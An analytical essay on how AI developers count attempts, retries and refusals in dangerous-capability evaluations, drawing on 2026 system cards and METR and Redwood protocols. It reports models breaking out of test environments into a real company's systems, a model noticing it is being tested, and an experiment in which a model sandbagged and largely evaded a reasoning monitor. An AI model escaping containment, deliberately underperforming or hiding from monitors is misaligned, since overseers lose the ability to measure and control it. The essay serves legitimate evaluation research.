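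The OpenAI models' breakout into Hugging Face's systems is a much more serious example. Discarding such a run as invalid would throw out evidence of an attack on a real company. The evaluators should count the original task as unsolved and assess the breakout separately against the cybersecurity threshold, because a real breakout is evidence of ability even if nobody planned it as a test.

How much skill a breakout demonstrates depends on how hard the barriers were to get past. A model needs very little skill to open an answer file that someone left in a shared folder, and a great deal more to find an unknown flaw in well-maintained isolation software. The evaluators would need to reconstruct each step and check whether the breakout succeeded mainly because of a mistake in their own setup.

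Evaluators also can't calculate a meaningful success rate from accidental breakouts. If a model escapes in 2 of 1,000 runs, it may have tried twice and succeeded both times, or tried in every run and nearly always failed. *Every Model Cheats* counts failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones, which helps separate a model's willingness from its ability. To measure the ability to escape directly, evaluators could rebuild the environment inside stronger containment and instruct a helpful-only model to break out, so that they know how many attempts it made.

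Telling a model not to cheat may reduce accidental breakouts without reducing the underlying skill. The reduction would then offer little reassurance about misuse, because an attacker would ask the model to break in. It would be more relevant to loss of control, where the concern includes what a model does without being asked.

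## What published threshold decisions reported about attempts

After choosing which runs to count, a developer still has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. Developers usually publish a report summarizing their tests and reasoning, often called a system card, around the time they release the model. Reports that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 differ in how much they disclose about attempts and in how much the attempts mattered to the decision.

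### Meta's Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 2026, covers the model behind the company's AI assistant. Meta judged Muse Spark to be "high risk" in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and "moderate or lower" risk in cybersecurity.

The chemistry and biology tests covered scientific knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting and the bottlenecks that would-be attackers face. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a set of virology questions, about the same as GPT-5.4. On biological bottlenecks it scored 50.0%, while the best of three open models scored 56.3%. On chemical bottlenecks it scored 66.7%, ahead of the best open model's 53.3%. Meta treated Muse Spark as high risk because it couldn't rule out a material contribution to the attacks described in its framework, though it didn't claim the scores proved the model could help someone build a weapon. It then added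 refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse, and judged the remaining risk acceptable for release.

The number of attempts hardly mattered to that decision. More attempts might have raised the scores, but Meta was already treating the model as high risk.

In cybersecurity, Meta relied on low scores, which may be low partly because the model had only one attempt. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the Cybench hacking challenges on a single attempt, which Meta compares with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. On CyberGym, another test of hacking agents, the single-attempt scores were 43.5% for Muse Spark and 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. Muse Spark scored about as well as its rivals on a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge, so its weakness seems to be in carrying out attacks.

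The Cybench comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic used 37 of the 40 challenges and Meta used all of them. Even if Opus 4.6 had failed the other three, it would have scored 86%, still well above Muse Spark's 65.4%. But a model can be worse than its rivals and still be above a threshold. With a second attempt at each challenge, Muse Spark's score could reach 88% if every challenge were equally hard for it, or stay at 65.4% if it always solved the same ones. Meta attributes its decision to a "substantial gap" between the model's abilities and what Meta's threat scenarios require, and cites refusals and misuse monitoring as further protection.

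Meta's report also includes an example of the same runs counted in two ways. CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can carry out attacks with many stages. Muse Spark scored zero. OpenAI had reported an average success rate of only 11% for GPT-5.4, but the model had solved 5 of the 11 challenges at least once. Meta notes that OpenAI didn't disclose how many attempts this took.

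The two figures imply that GPT-5.4 had at least four attempts at each challenge, if it had the same number at each. With three attempts each, five successes would have been 15% of the 33 runs. With four, they would have been 5 out of 44, which rounds to 11%. The figures don't imply a maximum.

GPT-5.4's average success rate was 11%, but it succeeded about 24% of the time on the challenges it could solve. At that rate, an attacker with five independent attempts at one of those challenges would have about a 75% chance of success, which would be hard to guess from the average alone.

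Muse Spark's result of zero is hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs. A model with an 11% chance of success on each attempt would fail all ten scenarios about 31% of the time if it had one attempt at each, but only about 0.3% of the time if it had five.

A model can also score low because it notices that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, found that Muse Spark showed this awareness more often than any other model it had examined. Meta found that the awareness had some effect on behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. Meta acknowledges that behavioral tests alone can't rule out a model that underperforms carefully enough to look credible.

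### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra, and 25 days later said that the model had one. Its August statement cited internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert opinions, but didn't name any tests or report scores or the number of attempts. OpenAI still paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, based on this evidence.

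By September, OpenAI had run more evaluations, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several in detail. Some of the scores below, including the first-attempt results on SRE-Bench, come from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a web article about the release.

| Test | Attempts | What counts as success | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (41 known flaws) | Five, combined | Stages of an exploit reached in any attempt | 100% | 78.5% |
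| ExploitBench, internal version (20 recent flaws) | Apparently several | Running the attacker's own code | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| SRE-Bench (262 programs to reverse engineer) | One | All six objectives met | 88.0% | 55.9% |
| SRE-Bench | Four | All six objectives met in any attempt | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench (22 targets) | Not stated | Recovering a protected file or code | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

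ExploitBench gives partial credit. For each flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the scoring program checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Running arbitrary code in any of five attempts earns full credit. Otherwise, the model gets credit for each sign it showed in at least one attempt. If one attempt shows six signs and another shows two others, the model scores 8 out of 16, even though neither attempt showed all eight.

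Astra's perfect score means that it ran arbitrary code at least once for each of the 41 flaws, but it doesn't mean Astra is perfectly reliable. A model with a 56% chance of success on each attempt would have an even chance of a perfect score under this rule. Astra was probably more reliable than that, since it scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

A bigger problem is that Astra's training data may have included some of these flaws. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw described in the task and used a different published flaw from memory instead. OpenAI acknowledges that such knowledge may have inflated the score. More attempts would make this worse, because they give a model more chances to recall something useful.

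OpenAI therefore built the internal version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra's 39.0% on this version isn't directly comparable with its 100% on the original, because the internal test measures how often the model ran arbitrary code and gives no credit for partial progress. The score also seems to average several attempts at each flaw, since 39% of 20 flaws would be 7.8, which is not a whole number. OpenAI reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during this test, which a count of solved tasks wouldn't show.

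SRE-Bench is the clearest case in which retries changed the scores but not the conclusion. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by about 32 points on the first attempt and 30 points within four. Some programs were much harder for Sol than others. It solved 55.9% of them on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, but would have solved about 96% within four if it had a 55.9% chance on every attempt at every program.

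These benchmarks support the decision, but most use known flaws or small, artificial tasks. OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns unknown flaws in "many" hardened systems, and the closest evidence came from experts who used Astra on a widely used browser and an operating system.

Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex scaffold with web access and up to 64 copies of itself working on parts of the task. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI didn't allow them to suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit for the browser. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public release and asked Astra to adapt the exploit, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra found several unknown flaws and used one to gain higher privileges within 12 hours.

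By a strict count, Astra's first attempt at a browser exploit failed because the exploit didn't work against the intended target. The experts' message corrected the target but gave no help with the solution, so the later success still counts as the model's own work. An attacker would have learned the same thing by trying the exploit on an up-to-date browser. It is less clear what "one attempt" means when 64 copies of a model can spend 41 hours testing and discarding ideas.

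OpenAI doesn't state how many of these expert-led runs failed. One confirmed exploit is enough to show that Astra can break into a hardened browser, so the missing count matters more for judging whether the results satisfy the word "many" in the definition. Two targets are not many, although Astra also found previously unknown flaws in other tests.

Outside results are mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in a database system, a browser engine and a mobile device. But it failed against all fully hardened targets, and the browser engine exploit worked with one of the browser's main protections turned off. Irregular tested the model without public internet access, which OpenAI's experts allowed, and doesn't give the number of attempts,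 so the model's failures are limited evidence that it can't do better. OpenAI had to judge whether successes on a few hardened systems would extend to many others, and caution seems reasonable when the harm could be severe.

Irregular also gave Astra the CyScenarioBench test on which GPT-5.4 had averaged 11%.

| Model on CyScenarioBench | Average success rate | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
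| Muse Spark | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 5 of 11, in an earlier version |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 |

Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average success rate more than doubled, while the share of tasks solved at least once rose only from 45% to 60%. Much of the improvement was therefore in how reliably the model succeeded. The average is also easier to compare across reports, because it doesn't tend to rise as evaluators add runs.

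### Refusals in OpenAI's biology tests

How OpenAI treated refusals mattered more than the number of attempts in its assessment of Astra's biological abilities. OpenAI used four tests to judge whether Astra had reached the company's High threshold, and counted refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this rule alone raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, past the indicative threshold of 80%. The increase implies that OpenAI counted 16 refusals as correct.

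Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of the four tests with refusals counted as correct, and on two without them. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High, and noted that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

The nonprofit SecureBio, which also tested Astra, excludes refused questions from its scores. On OpenAI's virology test, Astra scored 56% if refusals count as wrong and 63% if they count as right. Excluding refusals, as SecureBio does, would give about 60%. All three figures are far above the indicative threshold of 31%, so the treatment of refusals did not affect whether Astra exceeded it.

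OpenAI ruled out the Critical threshold using four tests that required predictions about proteins and viruses. It ran three of them on a helpful-only model as well as the standard one, and neither version reached the indicative thresholds. The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and worse on the third, which covered how changes to a protein affect its function. For that test, OpenAI used the higher of the two scores. This is a sensible guard against underestimating a model, although the higher score is still low if both versions have the same weakness.

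OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to deliberately underperform without being detected, which is another reason for caution. When researchers told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI had to tell Astra to underperform, so the experiment doesn't show that Astra did so in the biology tests.

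### Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It had treated several earlier models as CB-1, so it needed little further evidence to place a new model of similar strength there.

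For CB-2, Anthropic relied largely on comparing Opus 5.5 with Claude Mythos 5.1, an older model it had already judged to be below that level. The two models differed only modestly across the tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic argues that these weaknesses limit how well the model can replace scarce human expertise.

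Like OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, this argument depends on the earlier decision being right. If the tests of Mythos 5.1 allowed too few attempts or too small a budget, Opus 5.5 could get a similar score under the same conditions and both results would be too low.

The decision on Mythos 5.1 was based mostly on assessments by people who worked with the model. They found that it fell short in strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and matching its confidence to the quality of its technical advice. Only three experts gave feedback on its help with chemical weapons, so the result could depend heavily on which experts Anthropic chose and how they used the model.

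Attempts are hard to count in this kind of test because an expert who gets a poor answer can rephrase the question, point out the mistake or ask for ten more ideas. A good plan produced with such help is weak evidence that the model could replace the expert.

Budgets matter more clearly in the automated tests. In a task on modeling and designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool calls, a graphics processor and one million tokens, and told the human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. Those limits make the comparison between the model and a person reasonably fair, but a well-funded weapons program could pay for far more than a million tokens. A low score under that limit would therefore be weak evidence about what such a program could get from the model.

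Anthropic's conclusion may still be right. If experts keep finding the same errors of judgment across many conversations, extra tokens may not remove them. Readers could better assess this if they knew how many conversations each expert had, how often the errors appeared and whether the model corrected them when someone pointed them out.

The same comparison is less reassuring in cybersecurity. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 and its sibling, Fable 5.1, as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released, and Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. Anthropic reports "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. This does not rule them out, because a test with few attempts may miss an ability that appears once in fifty runs.

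Opus 5.5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026.

### What developers disclose

STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, calls for developers to explain what their tests measure, how they ran them and how the results affected their decisions. The same information is useful for cyber tests. OpenAI explained clearly how it ran ExploitBench, including exactly how the score combines five attempts. For Sandbox Bench, it reported the number of targets solved but not the number of attempts at each.

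Developers also use different rules for combining attempts, which makes their reports hard to compare. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, includes pass@12, pass@5 and the majority answer from 32 attempts in its survey of elicitation practices. For a question that a model answers correctly 30% of the time, pass@12 is about 99% and pass@5 is 83%.

Whether the majority answer is right also depends on how often the model repeats the same mistake. If its most common wrong answer appears 20% of the time and the rest are scattered, the most frequent of 32 answers will be right about 80% of the time. If one wrong answer appears 40% of the time, this falls to about 25%. A developer could therefore correctly report anything from 25% to 99% for models with the same first-attempt success rate.

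For CyScenarioBench, Irregular reports both the average success rate and the number of tasks solved at least once. This is better than reporting either alone, but it doesn't show how success rates vary across scenarios, which affects the risk. Astra averaged 59% and solved nine of ten scenarios. It might have succeeded about 66% of the time on each of the nine, or every time on five and 22.5% of the time on each of the other four. With three attempts per scenario, an attacker could expect to complete about 86% of the ten scenarios in the first case and 71% in the second.

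If developers published the number of successes and attempts for each task, readers could calculate pass@k themselves, for k up to the number of runs, and see whether a high total came from many fairly reliable successes or a few lucky ones. Readers would also need to know the token limit and any feedback the model received between attempts. OpenAI provides some of this information for MLE-Bench Revised, a set of machine-learning problems. It says that agents can submit up to three solutions and see their test scores before improving them.

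One of OpenAI's safeguard tests measures resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. An automated attacker gets a set number of tries, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also reports how the result changes as the attacker gets more tries. A similar curve for dangerous capabilities would show how quickly a user's chance of success grows with more attempts.

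Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. OpenAI doesn't name the browser or operating system that Astra broke into, because attackers could exploit the flaws before the makers fix them. Publishing the number of runs wouldn't create the same danger, since knowing whether an exploit took one attempt or twenty would barely help an attacker find it.

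## Which results should count, and for which threat

Meta's single-attempt scores and OpenAI's scores from five combined attempts can both be accurate, but a developer still has to choose which kind of result to compare with its threshold. The choice depends partly on what the developer wants to claim. In its advice to outside evaluators, OpenAI distinguishes between claims that a model has a capability, that one model outperforms another, and that a set of safeguards can withstand attack.

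When a test is meant to show what a model can do, OpenAI regards avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure. If a capable user would make twenty attempts, a test that allows only one gives the wrong score. When a test compares models, giving each model the same number of attempts matters more than what that number is. A comparison also can't show that either model has reached a threshold unless someone has already established whether one of them has.

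Claims about safeguards should be judged by the attacker's attempts. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, its experts found one jailbreak that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex to build software that reapplied the jailbreak throughout long sessions. A test with simpler prompts would not have shown how far such an attack could go. But OpenAI also warns that a test with too large a budget can make an attack look more likely or more severe than it is.

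A capability threshold calls for a capability claim, but evaluators can still disagree about which successes support one.

### Counting any valid success

Evaluators could treat a model as having a capability after a single valid success under the strongest credible elicitation. UK AISI and CAISI reasoned similarly about Kimi K3, although they weren't applying a developer's threshold. The best argument for the rule is Barnett and Thiergart's point that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do. An attacker who can keep trying also needs only one success.

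In its 2024 example protocol, METR objects that a threshold based on succeeding at least once is very noisy. If a model has a 5% chance of success per attempt, a ten-run test will record at least one success 40% of the time, so two evaluators who each run the test will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time. METR adds that people can rerun a noisy test until they get the result they want, and that the test looks untrustworthy if the same model gets a lower classification when retested.

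One argument for the rule is that a confirmed success would stand whatever happened in later runs, so a developer couldn't escape a bad result by testing again. But the same model has a 99.4% chance of at least one success in a hundred runs, so its classification would depend on how many runs the evaluators did. A single success is a good reason to test a model more closely, but a weak basis for restricting it unless someone can show that an attacker could make as many attempts as the evaluators did.

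### Counting only reliable success

METR's protocol instead averages the model's success over repeated runs. This average estimates the first-attempt success rate, so extra runs make the estimate more precise but don't tend to raise it. METR designed the protocol for autonomous systems, and most of its tasks are routine ones that a model would have to do reliably to gather resources and become hard to shut down. A model that succeeded at each task only 10% of the time would almost never complete a plan that required dozens of them.

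Averaging can hide dangerous abilities that a model shows only occasionally. METR acknowledges that an improvement from 0% to 10% should count for more than one from 70% to 80%. It also doesn't apply averaging to tasks like building a biological weapon, where one success in many attempts may be enough. For those tasks, METR suggests giving the agent about ten times the budget and letting it choose between parallel attempts, successive retries and one long effort. METR therefore supports averaging for routine tasks and something closer to the result after retries for tasks that an attacker needs to complete only once.

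METR (2024) doesn't want evaluators to accept every failed first attempt. Its elicitation guidelines separate "spurious" failures, which have an easy and general fix, from "real" ones, which don't. For example, a failure is spurious if an agent submits an answer without checking it, despite having plenty of tokens left. Evaluators can fix the problem and rerun the task, correct it and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. A failure is real if the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators should try to fix real failures on practice tasks, but not correct them in the test itself.

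METR also notes that a fix that helps on one task may hurt on another. For instance, a general reminder to check answers could help some runs, but in others the agent might check every step and run out of tokens before it finishes.

METR says that an attentive person with no specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure of this kind, and that the same mistake should recur. A verification prompt passes this test if it only reminds the model to check its answer, but not if it hints at the chemistry. METR described these categories as informed guesses that it had not yet tested. In its collection of evaluation resources, it also cautions that evaluators who treat real failures as spurious will overestimate the model's capabilities.

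### Counting what the actor could achieve

Evaluators can also match the attempts, budget, access and verifier in a test to what the person or system in the threat model would have. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework supports this approach in principle, saying that tests should approximate what an adversary could extract. The Frontier Model Forum describes "threat simulation" tests that come close to it in practice. Novices carry out a safe imitation of the main steps of an attack, with and without the model, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. The advantage of this approach is that the result relates directly to the harm the threshold is meant to prevent.

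Evaluators have to guess what the actor can do. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the abilities of the most capable states are classified, and that attackers may find routes nobody considered. A developer that wants to release a model could also justify doing so by assuming an attacker with little money or skill.

However, the other ways of counting also make assumptions about the attacker. A first-attempt score assumes the attacker gets one try, while counting any success assumes the attacker gets as many tries as the evaluators. It is better to state the assumption than to leave it implicit. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations, with review by outside experts. If a developer can't defend them, nobody should draw conclusions from the results beyond the specific tests.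 Outside review makes it harder for developers to rely on an assumption just because it is convenient, though the assumptions may still be wrong.

### Adding a margin for later improvements

An attacker may have better tools next year than evaluators have today. METR's protocol therefore raises the measured score to allow for later improvements before comparing it with the threshold. Lowering the threshold by a corresponding amount has the same effect.

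To calculate the score, evaluators sort tasks into bands by how long they take a person. The first band covers one to four minutes, and each later band covers tasks four times as long as the one before. Evaluators average the model's success rates within each band, then add the averages to get a level, L. The horizon in hours is

H = 4^L / 60

A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks in the first five bands, and on none of the longer tasks, has a level of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Suppose its developer sets the threshold at eight hours and expects better scaffolds to double the horizon before the next test. The developer would then compare 3.4 hours with the eight-hour threshold, which is equivalent to comparing 1.7 hours with four.

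A margin lets developers allow for improvements without inventing them first. METR wanted a small team to be able to complete the whole protocol in about a month for a few million dollars. It considers a month of unsuccessful elicitation moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team might miss a simple trick, and progress elsewhere might later make the gains easier to achieve.

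Nobody knows how large the margin should be. The main estimate from METR (2024) was 8 points, the gain from its improvements to GPT-4 agents, but that gain wasn't statistically significant. METR thought the estimate might be too high because it had chosen tasks likely to show differences between agents. It might also be too low, because METR couldn't train the model's weights directly. An 8-point margin would have been far too small to cover the 66-point gain from the Naptime scaffold.

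The margin needed may have changed since then. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* guesses that the gap between what models can do and what people elicit from them has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. The commenter reasons that developers now use reinforcement learning to bring out much of the easily accessible ability, but is less confident about messy real-world tasks where success is hard to check. Much of the work in an attack is of this kind.

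Barnett and Thiergart raise a more basic objection to safety buffers that rely on warning signs. A developer may expect a model to show some easier ability well before the dangerous one, but the two could appear close together or at the same time. Even careful measurement of the easier ability would then give no warning.

To account for uncertainty, METR proposes setting the first thresholds very conservatively. When a model crosses one, the developer would often pause and design better tests before paying for expensive safeguards, so an overly large margin would mainly cause delay. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy, similarly sets conservative threshold scores because simple benchmarks are only rough proxies for dangerous abilities. Because a developer under commercial pressure might design the new tests to get the answer it wants, METR calls for independent experts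 to examine them.

In 2024, METR thought that an autonomous model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose substantial catastrophic risk. Its lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours. METR calculated that figure differently, but the gap is so large that the one-hour limit, its most conservative, probably can't reassure anyone about today's leading models.

### When a failed test can limit the risk

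Any rule for concluding that a model is below a threshold needs a way to interpret the model's failures. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as producing an upper limit on a particular model's score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment, such as how many hidden flaws the model inserts into a company's code each month. Evaluators build a similar task, get the model to perform as well as it can, and use the result to estimate a limit on the real risk.

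Redwood's limit applies only to what can happen in a specific deployment, so it conflicts less than it seems to with Barnett and Thiergart's argument that evaluations can't establish upper limits. Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with everything the model might be able to do. They accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse, as long as the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities.

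Redwood calls this kind of test human-bounding elicitation. The evaluators stand in for people who might prompt, scaffold or fine-tune the model to do harm, and the limit holds if the evaluators are at least as capable as those people. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than all the likely lone terrorists combined.

Evaluators have to account for the number of attempts users will make as well as their skill. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. A team that makes 50 attempts has about a 5% chance of seeing a success. If 5,000 users make one attempt each, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. A skilled team can therefore underestimate the risk from a large number of less skilled users, unless it makes more attempts or has an advantage that greatly raises its success rate, such as access to a helpful-only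 model.

The limit also becomes outdated as methods improve, so Redwood suggests running the tests again whenever conditions change. Retesting works only while the model stays on the developer's servers. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators lose most of their advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights.

Redwood uses a separate term, generalization-bounding elicitation, for tests of what the model itself might do. Something the model encounters in use could trigger dangerous behavior that never appeared in testing. Showing that the evaluators are more skilled than any likely attacker doesn't help here, because the ability can emerge without an attacker to elicit it. The developer has to argue either that the model is unlikely to sandbag or that training has removed the sandbagging.

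Redwood lists three kinds of evidence that a model isn't sandbagging: it can't work out how to, its scores follow earlier trends, and its pattern of strengths and weaknesses looks normal. The first is harder to rely on since an OpenAI experiment in which a monitor missed most of Astra's deliberately wrong answers. The other two can still help where performance is predictable, because a model that underperforms on only a few tasks may have a noticeable gap in its results. But if nobody knows how well a model should do on an unusual task, a low score won't look suspicious.

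### One model and three threats

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of completing a harmful task on each attempt. If tested ten times, it would have about a 60% chance of failing every time, so a developer could easily record a score of zero. How dangerous the model is depends on who uses it and what happens when it fails.

The first attacker has a private copy of some software and wants to break into it. The attacker can easily make many attempts and can tell immediately whether an exploit works. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

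Another attacker targets a live network, where each failure has a 20% chance of leading defenders to discover the attack and end it. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds, d the chance that a failure ends the campaign, and S the chance of eventual success. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails without being stopped and is back in the same position:

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives

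S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p = 0.05) and each failed attempt has a 20% chance of being discovered (d = 0.2), an attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or are discovered will succeed with probability 0.05/0.24, or about 21%. Four or five attempts with no risk of discovery would give about the same chance.

A third person is trying to carry out a laboratory procedure and has enough materials for three attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14%.

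The table shows how these results change with the model's success rate. The last column gives the number of test runs, all of them failures, that a developer would need to be 95% confident that the actor's chance of eventual success is below 10%.

| Threat | 1% per attempt | 5% per attempt | 30% per attempt | Failed runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cheap attempts with instant checking | 39% | 92% | Over 99.9% | 1,422 |
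| Unlimited attempts, 20% risk of being stopped after each failure | 5% | 21% | 68% | 137 |
| Three laboratory attempts | 3% | 14% | 66% | 86 |

Ten failures wouldn't be enough for any of these threats. The figures also depend on assumptions about the attacker. If the developer's limit were a 20% chance of eventual success, the attack on the live network would be just over it, but assuming a 22% risk of discovery instead of 20% would put it just under.

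Thresholds based on how much a model helps someone also require a comparison with what that person could do without it. Suppose the first attacker's chance of success per attempt is 2% without the model and 5% with it. Over 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 64% without the model and 92% with it. The model therefore adds 3 percentage points on one attempt and 28 over 50, but the ratio between the chances with and without it falls from 2.5 to about 1.4. Evaluators have to allow the same number of retries with and without the model, and say whether they are measuring the difference or the ratio.

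### What attempts in a laboratory involve

The 14% figure assumes that laboratory attempts are independent and have the same odds of success, which isn't true of a novice's attempts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, while the others also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders.

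Participants could attempt each task as many times as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The table lists reported attempt counts and completion rates, some calculated from the reported differences and ratios between the groups.

| Task | Completed, internet only | Completed, with AI | Median attempts to succeed (internet only, with AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 8, 5 |
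| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 4, 3 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 2, 2 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 2, 2 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 2, 2 |
| Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus | 6.6% | 5.2% | Not given |

The 5.2% is the share of people who completed all three main tasks after every retry they had time for. Unlike the similar 5% in the invented example, it already includes retries, so evaluators can't put it into the formula for repeated attempts.

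The low numbers of attempts are also easy to misread. The median of two for assembling DNA covers only people who eventually succeeded, so it doesn't mean that each attempt had about an even chance of working. Many others never succeeded. Before starting the practical work, participants had to find a method and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The group with AI requested materials for the DNA task sooner but got them right at about the same rate, because the models often gave incorrect sequences and reagents.

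Hong and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on the three main tasks combined or on any single task. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner on average, which would matter to someone with limited time.

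The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and access to DNA sequencing results within 24 hours. Someone without such support might find the work harder. But participants used models from mid-2025 and had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

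The trial also gives a reason for caution about expert estimates of how many novices would succeed, whatever the threat model. Before it took place, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the main tasks. Their prediction for the AI group was about five times too high. A developer that relies on such estimates should expect errors of this size, which could go in either direction.

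### Systems that retry on their own

An autonomous system can retry without waiting for a person, and may be able to run many attempts at once. METR's protocol covers systems that act without human help, even if a person starts them, for example by stealing the weights and giving the model a harmful goal. Such a system could keep trying until it ran out of computing resources or someone stopped it. If its failures go unnoticed, the result after retries describes the danger better than the first-attempt rate.

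On a developer's own servers, monitoring can prevent a model from trying again after a failure. The formula for the live network applies here too, with d as the chance that monitors notice a failed attempt and the developer then stops the system. For a model with a 5% success rate, eventual success is about 5.5% if d is 90%, barely above the first-attempt rate. If d is only 1%, eventual success is 84%. A developer that wants to rely on first-attempt results for an autonomous threat therefore also has to test its monitoring, and catching one copy of the model is of limited use if the developer lets the others continue.

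The formula assumes that every attempt has the same odds of success. A capable system might wait until monitoring is weak or the target is exposed. Its success rate would then be higher than its average in tests where evaluators told it when to start.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators cannot rule out autonomous harm without getting close to the true limit of what a model can do, and that nobody yet knows how to justify a claim to have done so. This standard is much harder to meet than outperforming a human attacker. It makes a rule that counts only first attempts especially risky, and it limits how much confidence a developer should place even in hundreds of failed runs.

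### A procedure for reaching a decision

The result that should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold is what the relevant actor could achieve, with a margin for improvements expected before the next test. Any valid success should lead to further testing. Evaluators should publish the first-attempt rate as well, since it makes models easier to compare and lets readers calculate the risk from a different attacker. In practice, the developer could proceed as follows:

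1. Describe the actor before testing. The description should cover skill, access to the model, money, time, number of attempts, ability to recognize success and the consequences of failure. Outside experts should review it.
2. Set the chance of eventual success that counts as crossing the threshold. Choose the scaffold, the budget, the number of runs and the rules for excluding runs at the same time.
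3. Run fresh attempts, check the successes, and test any allowed feedback or verification prompts separately.
4. Report the first-attempt rate and the chance of success within the actor's limits, both with their uncertainty. OpenAI recommends also reporting the number of attempts and retries, tokens, elapsed time and cost.
5. Add the margin and explain its size. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they believe the margin is sufficient. It suggests having another team try to beat the score.
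6. If the remaining uncertainty includes the threshold, run more tests or treat the model as having crossed it. METR recommends this rule, with a statistical correction for evaluators who stop as soon as they get a result below the threshold.

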